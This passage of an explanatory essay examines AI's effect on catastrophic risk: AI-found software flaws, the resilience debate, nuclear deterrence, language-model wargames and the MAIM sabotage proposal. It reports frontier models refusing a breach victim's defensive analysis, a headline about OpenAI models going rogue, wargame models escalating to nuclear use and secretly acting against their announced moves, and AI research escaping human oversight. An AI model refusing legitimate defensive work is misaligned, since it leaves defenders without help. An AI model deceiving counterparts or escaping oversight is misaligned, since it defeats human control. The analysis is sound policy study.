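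Repairs have sped up too. *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites figures from Synack, which sells security testing, showing that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025. Synack's customers probably take more care over security than most.

A backlog seems to be building up in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its strongest models to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published flaws to them, about 0.5%, in its study of the first half of 2026. Cornelißen reports that the number of published flaws credited to Anthropic had risen to 442 by 9 November. Some findings may be false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed others without publishing them, so the gap doesn't measure how many flaws remain open.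 But people still have to check and repair what AI finds, and Help Net Security identifies them as the bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers. The developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into many products, closed its reward scheme for bug reports in January because AI-written reports were swamping his team.

This backlog is dangerous if attackers have similar models. The overlap between what attackers and defenders discover helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. Otherwise, attackers may find a flaw before it is fixed.

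In December 2021, defenders had to respond to a flaw that affected much of the internet at once. It was in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of products, and it let attackers take over machines that ran the tool. Quebec's government temporarily shut down nearly 4,000 websites as a precaution. A month later the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had seen no significant intrusions through the flaw, but warned that some attackers might be waiting to act. Defenders largely held out, but it took a frantic effort, even though the flaw was widely known and attackers did not have today's AI.

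Less famous flaws get no such effort. Many supermarkets control their refrigeration with a device called the XWEB EVO, whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March. After VulnCheck published flaws in the device, one of VulnCheck's decoys recorded an attempted attack within 1 hour and 40 minutes. French investigators found controllers of the same brand among the equipment compromised in the sabotage of refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets. France attributes that sabotage to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck saw no link between it and the attacks on its decoys.

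### What a catastrophic cyberattack would require

Spoiled food in 700 supermarkets is expensive but very far from a global catastrophe. The worst cyberattacks of the previous decade also fell far short of one. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. Ten times that damage would have counted as catastrophic in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

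Killing millions is much harder. In a country of 100 million people, about a million die in an ordinary year. A month-long national blackout that raised the death rate by half would kill about 40,000 people. To kill a million in that month, the attack would have to raise the death rate to thirteen times normal. Water, food and medical supplies would probably have to fail across the whole country, with little outside help.

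An attacker would have to break into many separately run networks and strike them at nearly the same time. Engineers can reinstall software in days, so the attacker would also have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers. It would then have to keep operators from running systems by hand and repair crews from catching up. AI agents could help most with the break-ins, since they can work on hundreds of networks at once without hundreds of skilled hackers. This is easier still when many networks use the same software. AI does less to prolong the damage once people are disconnecting machines and driving out to substations.

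A state is the attacker most likely to have the resources for all this, and it has to fear retaliation. A cyberattack could also lead to catastrophe indirectly, by disrupting nuclear command or starting a war. But the 2026 evidence on software flaws mainly concerns theft, extortion and disruption. Even a clear advantage for attackers at these would not show that they could kill millions.

### The case for wide access

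Supporters of wide access think society protects itself better by becoming harder to hurt than by keeping AI from dangerous people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether a salesman or a fraudster sends it, so they would put most defences outside the model, in spam filters, browsers and operating systems. These protections work whichever model or person wrote the email.

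Narayanan and Kapoor call this strategy resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They expect nonproliferation to fail as the technology gets cheaper, and to do harm in the meantime. If a few companies supply everyone, those companies gain more power, and one flaw in a popular model affects all its users at once. Fewer outsiders can study the models or build defences with them.

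Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and air filtration, without giving a central authority the power to decide who is dangerous. He thinks people can protect themselves without submitting to a powerful protector when defence is easy. In *d/acc* (2025) he also suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, in case defensive acceleration is not enough.

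The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is this camp's best example. The company wanted AI to analyse the attack, but leading American models refused to process the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it could run on its own systems without sending the attacker's data or any stolen passwords to an outside firm. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that the model helped to contain the attack. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that the company used it later, to investigate the intrusion after staff had contained it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders under attack cannot wait for a company to vet them because they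 need near-frontier tools within hours or minutes.

In this case, an American company benefited from the fragmentation that worries critics. If it had been limited to American suppliers, which were all similarly cautious, it would have had to do without this kind of help. But the example is stronger support for giving defenders fast access than for open release. A vetting scheme that approved companies in advance could have met much of the need, though only for companies that had thought to apply.

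### Where defenders fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organisations, whose security lags behind the best. It points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result assumes that companies will invest in defence. A hospital with old computers and one overworked technician may remain at the stage where AI helps the attacker, even as Google moves beyond it.

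Google's progress can even make that hospital less safe. Attackers can learn from every published fix where the flaw was, and AI helps them build a working attack sooner. Organisations that update automatically are safe by then, but those that haven't installed the fix are still vulnerable.

The same gap exists between countries. Bengio and colleagues note that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Public use is only a rough guide to a country's cyber defences, but defenders who rarely use AI will probably be slow to benefit from it. Low AI use in a poor country doesn't hold attackers back, because they can strike from anywhere.

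Biology may favour attackers more fundamentally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. An attacker needs only one design that works, while a defender has to recognise the agent and then develop, test, manufacture and deliver a treatment, which takes longer than sending out a software update.

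In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the answer would be a defence that covers every line of attack at once. Clean indoor air and good masks work against nearly any airborne pathogen, including ones nobody has designed yet, while a vaccine for a single virus leaves other lines of attack open. Both measures require a great deal of money and installation but no advanced AI, so for biology the case for resilience depends on governments paying for it before an attack.

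### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two camps. She accepts that AI could soon make mass-casualty attacks much easier, and that some people would attempt them. She rejects permanent nonproliferation because the danger lies in a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may need an enormous computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

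Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and spreading widely. In that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some of the preparation uses AI, such as searching critical software for flaws with the newest model. Much of it doesn't, and her examples of this include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from an attack.

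She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay wide release, or forecast the capability before it arrives. The buffer is long enough if

delay before wide access + advance warning ≥ time needed to put defences in place.

If open models trail the frontier by about seven months, as Chinese models are estimated to, and testers could foresee a capability five months before it arrived, defenders would have about a year to prepare. That is plenty of time for browsers that update themselves and for organisations that take 38 days to install a fix, but too little to replace every refrigeration controller whose maker no longer supports it, let alone the control systems of old power stations. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the publication of the virus's genome to approval in Western countries, and many poor countries waited much longer for supplies.

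Shortening the time defenders need to protect their systems may be easier than lengthening the delay before attackers get the same AI. Governments could pay maintainers to fix the backlog of flaws found by AI, require manufacturers to support industrial equipment for longer, and arrange in advance for hospitals and utilities to have access to the newest models. Foreign defenders need access too. The June 2026 US order blocking foreign access to two of Anthropic's models cut off defenders along with any attackers.

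Toner admits that all this may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, she is not optimistic that we would cope. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded far better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Fragmentation can also shorten the buffer. If nine developers hold back the open release of a dangerous model for a year but a tenth releases an equivalent after three months, everyone has only three months to prepare.

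## Does nuclear deterrence still prevent war when several states have military AI?

Deterrence by punishment is much more likely to work against states than against terrorist groups. If it holds, AI rivalry between nuclear powers could be expensive and tense without causing a catastrophic war.

### The case for nuclear caution

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make more states careful. Leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win with tolerable losses, and they are often wrong. Against a nuclear-armed state, he argued, they don't need to calculate precisely, because even reckless leaders can see that a few warheads on their own cities would outweigh almost anything they could gain. The weaker side doesn't have to match the stronger one's arsenal, because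 a small force deters as long as the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. In 1988 Waltz wrote that the probability of major war between states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero".

Better AI would not obviously weaken nuclear deterrence. A state could have far better drones and hackers than a nuclear-armed rival and still lose its largest cities if it pushed that rival too far. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, the security specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that AI can give one country only limited dominance while its adversaries keep a secure second strike. If they are right, the number of states with military AI matters less than whether the nuclear powers among them can still retaliate.

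No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but some have fought smaller ones. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz could fairly say that both sides kept these fights limited. But 77 years is a short record for judging the risk of such a rare event. If the chance of a major nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for that long.

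### Accidents and organisations

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, objected that Waltz treated each state as a single careful mind. In practice, nuclear weapons are looked after by large military organisations, which follow routines, compete for budgets and hide embarrassing mistakes. Sagan expected some new nuclear powers to neglect the expensive work of making their forces hard to destroy, and some officers to favour preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. He also expected accidents, because a nuclear force must be ready to fire at short notice but must never fire without authority, and steps that make one of these more certain often make the other less so.

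*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) recounts a case from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force rushed to get new Minuteman missiles ready at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authority. The paper also cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in US early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one before dismissing it.

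Waltz's side can reply that none of this led to war. The record fits both men's theories, but they differ on how much AI matters. If fear of the weapons keeps leaders careful, AI changes little. If the world survived because people kept catching errors in time, AI matters a great deal if it leaves them less time or makes errors harder to recognise.

### Arms races and war

Waltz's argument implies that an arms race between nuclear powers wastes money without bringing war much closer. Older statistics suggest that arms races are dangerous. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Michael Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 (82%) escalated to war, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71. This difference is unusually large for research on war.

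Critics soon objected to how Wallace coded his cases. He split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a few enormous wars supplied many of the 23 escalations, even though the pairs were hardly independent. His index also multiplied the two sides' military growth together, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race when the other had barely responded. Paul Diehl (1983) applied stricter rules and found that only a quarter of the disputes preceded by a build-up on both sides became wars. About three-quarters of the wars followed no such build-up. Susan Sample later found some evidence of a link between arms races and war, mainly in the period before nuclear weapons.

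Even Wallace's original figures would not show that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they already expect a war. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them. This evidence is therefore a weak basis for predicting whether an AI arms race between nuclear powers would lead to war.

Having several rivals makes an arms race harder to stop. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich pointed out in 2022 that two nuclear powers can have parity with each other, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If America has as many weapons as Russia and China together, Russia can match America and China together only if China has none. Waltz would answer that no state needs parity. He is right if every state has a force that can survive an attack, but AI might put the survival of those forces in doubt.

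### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A disarming strike is close to impossible today. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker doesn't know where all of its opponent's mobile launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside launch. It argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

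There are three main ways in which AI might help an attacker:

- **Finding launchers.** Software could combine satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and underwater sensors to follow missile trucks and submarines continuously.
- **Interfering with command.** A state may keep all its missiles and still fail to retaliate if the order to launch never arrives.
- **Improving missile defence.** Better tracking could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys and stop more of the missiles that survive the first strike.

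Suppose an attacker destroys each of n launchers with probability q, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that none survives is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 20 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has about one chance in 38,000 of destroying them all, and should expect ten to survive. Raising the figure to 99% would be extremely difficult, and would still leave a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. A single surviving missile submarine may carry dozens of warheads. Small arsenals are much more vulnerable, so AI would threaten the deterrent of a state such as North Korea long before it threatened Russia's.

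Missile defences can make up for a first strike that destroys fewer than 99% of the launchers. If the strike destroys 90% of them and defences stop 90% of the missiles fired by the rest, only 1% of the original force gets through. With one missile per launcher, this matches the 99% row of the table. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, also argues, without giving numbers, that defences only have to be good enough to stop what the first strike missed.

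The assumption most likely to fail is that the loss of each launcher is independent of the others. If all 100 launchers rely on one communications network and the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling it, the chance of no retaliation is 90%, although the average number of launchers disabled is the same as in the first row. However, the attacker could not test such a method on the real network without risking discovery, and a leader would have to accept the possible loss of several cities if it failed the first time.

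### Hiding, hardening and better warning

The defending state can respond, and it can use AI too. It can move launchers more often, study how its own forces look to enemy sensors, and build decoys. If it adds 300 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, and the attacker has weapons for only 100 targets, about 75 of the real launchers escape attack. It can also keep several separate ways of sending a launch order.

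Nuclear deterrence depends little on advanced technology, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and missiles can run on technology familiar in the 1950s. Submarines are hard to find because they are small and scattered across a vast ocean. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would not stop coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers or a bomb smuggled into the country beforehand.

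Countermeasures take time, though. A new class of submarines can take well over a decade to design and build, so a sudden advance in tracking could leave a state exposed for years. A state that merely suspects such an advance may also behave dangerously. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how fear of a disarming strike would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, where they would have to treat increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack as serious. The same fear might lead a government to attack a rival's AI projects before they succeeded.

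Another response is to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help ensure that it could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop Again* that such a system can strengthen deterrence because it removes the benefit of destroying a country's command network. However, a mistaken reading could also start a war without any person deciding to start one.

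AI may help more with early warning. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it could make warning systems more accurate, which would reduce false alarms and missed attacks. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate system's alarms are mostly false. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99.9% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The chance that an alarm is real is then only about 0.1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 100,000, that chance rises to about 9%, and the average gap between false alarms grows from under three years to more than 270.

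This is a large gain, unless people stop doubting the alarms. If officers would have acted on one in a thousand of the old false alarms, the benefit would disappear only if they acted on more than one in ten of the new ones. That could happen, because few people would dare to ignore an alarm that sounds once in several generations.

Two incidents from 1983 show the danger of mistaken fears of a nuclear attack. In September, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November, the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been using a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that bias in this process contributed to the scare.

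### What armed forces are adopting

Most publicly known military AI is for conventional war. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems in every military service. It would be the twelfth US combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. The Pentagon intends to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

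An interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the new command. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), it will bring soldiers, engineers and private companies together in rapid development cycles and move spending decisions closer to frontline units. The department plans to test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth's reason was that war is changing faster than military procurement.

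He has evidence for that. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A military that waited ten years for a perfect drone would lose to one that improved a mediocre drone every month. But such frequent changes leave less time to test how a system behaves when an enemy jams or deceives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces often measure success by how many AI systems they field and how fast, which encourages them to deploy too early. Neither the Shenzhen understanding nor the Geneva decision yet limits what armed forces can field.

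Nuclear command is mostly separate from conventional forces, and the United States and China have agreed to keep it under human control. But a conventional conflict can still affect it, because some satellites and command centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If targeting software selects a radar station for attack because it guides enemy aircraft, and the station also warns of nuclear attack, its owner may conclude that a strike to disarm its nuclear forces has begun.

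### Escalation by speed

The Federation of American Scientists considers shorter decision times to be current AI's most important effect on stability. AI speeds up detection, analysis and communication, and each improvement looks useful by itself. But once one side can act within minutes, the other worries about the consequences of taking an hour. Commanders skip checks and involve fewer people in each decision, and a pause for verification can look like weakness. After a strike, leaders may find it politically difficult to admit that they acted on an error.

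Two autonomous systems can also react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. For example, a patrol drone might lose its signal because of a technical fault, and its software might treat the loss as enemy jamming and fire at the likely source. The other side's system would return fire and alert nearby units, which would do the same. Officers on both sides would then see their own forces under attack and have no quick way to establish that the fighting began with a fault. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, has compared such a spiral to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes before most of the loss reversed. Nobody has the authority to halt a battle between rival states the way an exchange can halt trading.

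Speed can also help deterrence. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If AI cuts the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes to think, unless their war plans require them to decide eight minutes sooner. A state whose submarines would survive any attack can wait before responding. Fast conflict is therefore most dangerous for states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses this risk on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026).

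Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person exercises judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine seems more capable than oneself, and it gets stronger when people are hurried. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is refusing good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. According to the paper, reducing one fault doesn't automatically reduce the other.

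That result is encouraging because it suggests that training works. But it comes from an experiment, and the study recommends tests on non-commissioned officers and on officers later in their careers, who have different experience. The study also notes that if a military's procedures rely too much on AI, an individual operator's caution makes little difference.

### Wargames between language models

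To study what advice AI might give officials in a crisis, researchers have begun letting language models run imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which copies of the same language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began peacefully, and ran each combination ten times. In every scenario, the models tended to build up their nations' armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

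GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21% of its actions in the peaceful scenario, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. For GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, the share was about 7%. One of its explanations ended, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long obsolete, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

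In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

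At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes connected with the fighting, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 16 games (76%) a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one aimed at the enemy's homeland. The rates for each model, counting both sides when it played itself, were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
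|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed this behaviour.

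Payne's figures for all-out war include wars caused by simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's nuclear action with one up to three steps more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the game for ending immediately afterwards, which gave GPT-5.2 no chance to respond to the news that its escalation had been unintended. In real crises, leaders have sometimes used that chance to explain themselves.

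The scoring is a bigger problem. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. These rules reward escalation, which a secure second strike is supposed to make pointless. A model playing to win would have good reason to escalate, regardless of what it might advise a real president.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports quite different results from Payne's. The researchers put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, but let them set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The dispute became a nuclear war only when the researchers told that side to settle it on its own terms.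 They ran each version just a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with relatively little on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text learns the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about models from the games they play against each other, but little about how human leaders would behave.

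The models' answers are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt or running it again changed the decision. According to the same paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

So the 95% rate should not be read as a forecast of what happens when a government consults a model. Officials would ask for options, challenge the answer and compare it with other advice, and they will use newer models. The instability is more worrying for real use. People can easily discount a model they know is always too aggressive, but one whose advice changes with the wording of a question may give a hurried staff officer whatever answer the question suggested. If several rivals use different models, each also has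 to guess how the others' models will behave.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Other conflicts may also draw rival great powers into war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues studied wars between smaller states, civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups, and set out two models of how this could happen.

Their direct model follows a single conflict as it escalates. In words, the expected number of great-power wars a year is:

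smaller conflicts per year × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share in which somebody defuses it)

They give no numerical estimates, but the formula can be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, close to the 61 that researchers counted in 2024. If 10% draw in rival great powers, 10% of those create serious pressure, and diplomats defuse 98% of the resulting crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.012 a year, or roughly a 1.2% annual chance of one. If diplomats defuse only 96%, the risk doubles. A small loss of skill or time in crisis management can therefore raise the risk as much as doubling the number of conflicts.

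The indirect model multiplies three quantities: how far smaller wars destabilise relations in general, how often great powers have crises, and how often a crisis becomes a war. A destabilising effect of 1 means no change, and 1.5 would raise the risk by half even if no particular war spread. Smaller wars could have this effect if disinformation destroyed trust between governments, or if a battlefield success with new weapons persuaded everyone to arm faster. Kempkey and colleagues note that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange knowledge from the war in Ukraine.

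The best objection comes from the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. Proxies can prevent escalation because they let a great power pursue a limited aim and deny involvement. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea, and both governments found it convenient to keep quiet. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the pressure to escalate was real, and that people contained it through direct communication, hours in which to decide, and shared limits on nuclear use. AI could undermine communication through disinformation and leave less time to decide by speeding up fighting, though they accept that it might also improve warning and crisis management.

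Smaller wars also spread skills. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports in 2025 said that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. The rise in attacks began well before those reports, so Ukraine doesn't explain it, and so far human skill has spread, not AI. But veterans can supply practical experience of evading defences, which an AI model's written advice lacks.

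Kempkey and colleagues state that they judge only the direction of each effect. When they call an increase "likely", they mean that the risk probably goes up, perhaps by very little. They set out to test the assumption that smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophe than great-power conflict, and found it poorly supported. But they estimated neither risk, and a list of plausible routes to disaster cannot show whether smaller wars pose even a tenth of the risk that great-power conflict does.

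## Can states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI?

States could also go to war over AI. A government may start a preventive war if it expects a rival's next system to leave it permanently weaker. In theory, this can happen even when leaders on both sides are careful and understand the situation perfectly.

### Why a state might attack before a breakthrough

Suppose two states must divide one unit of something valuable, such as territory or influence, in each of two periods. They can agree on a split or fight. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and a war reduces each side's payoff by c, whenever it happens. One state is declining. It would win a war in the first period with probability p, but its chance falls to q in the second because its rival will have a powerful new AI by then.

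If the declining state attacks today, it expects 2p − c, since victory brings both units. If it waits, the most its rival can offer today is the whole unit. Tomorrow the rival has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is q − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q − c, and the state attacks if

2p − c > 1 + q − c, which simplifies to 2p > 1 + q.

With p = 0.7, the left side is 1.4. At q = 0.1, the right side is 1.1, so the state attacks. At q = 0.5, the right side is 1.5, so the state waits.

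Both states would gain from a deal that gave the declining one 0.7 in each period, because they would avoid the losses of a war. But both can see today that the rising state will be tempted to stop handing over the 0.7 tomorrow, when its opponent would have only a one-in-ten chance of beating it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard proof that a shift in power can cause war in this way even when neither side is hiding anything.

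The condition changes if war is so destructive that c is larger than q. The declining state would then rather accept nothing tomorrow than fight, so waiting is worth at most 1, and it attacks only if 2p − c > 1. With p = 0.7, any c above 0.4 keeps the peace, however weak the state expects to become. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that, unless leaders believed that their country would not survive the peace either. Sabotage is more tempting because a state loses much less by it than by going to war.

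The declining state also has to believe the breakthrough is likely enough. Suppose q falls to 0.1 if the breakthrough happens and stays at 0.7 if it doesn't. If war costs are small, the state attacks only when it thinks the breakthrough is more than 50% likely.

### Would a lead in AI bring dominance?

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could weaken a nuclear power so drastically. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The stronger side can lose the auction if it cares less about the outcome. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it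 quite safe from invasion. A country made rich by AI would face the same obstacle if it attacked a nuclear power.

Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. An AI cannot predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It may design a brilliant drone swarm, but people still have to build the factories and retrain the army, and they will disagree about how. But he accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that a short lead might matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

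If he is right, a government has little reason to start a preventive war over AI, but it might start one anyway. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false expectation of being dominated is as dangerous as a true one. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do for its armed forces. This advice is hard to follow when companies exaggerate to attract investors.

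China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies pay for the pioneering work, copy the results and aim to put them to better use, in which case bombing a laboratory would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only months, so this strategy has worked fairly well so far.

The collection's contributors disagree about whether faster AI development increases the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the long period before AGI, when no government can be sure what its rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners. Both could be right, since a faster race could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents and misuse.

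### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal for preventing a bid for dominance, assumes that dominance is possible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. Other states could not trust it to hold back, and even a well-meaning state might lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone.

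The main fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors, with little human oversight. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that nobody could close. The paper concludes that no great power would wait for a rival to get that far. It would sabotage the rival's project first, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

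The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on AI facilities.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.

MAIM also assumes that the target is easy to attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

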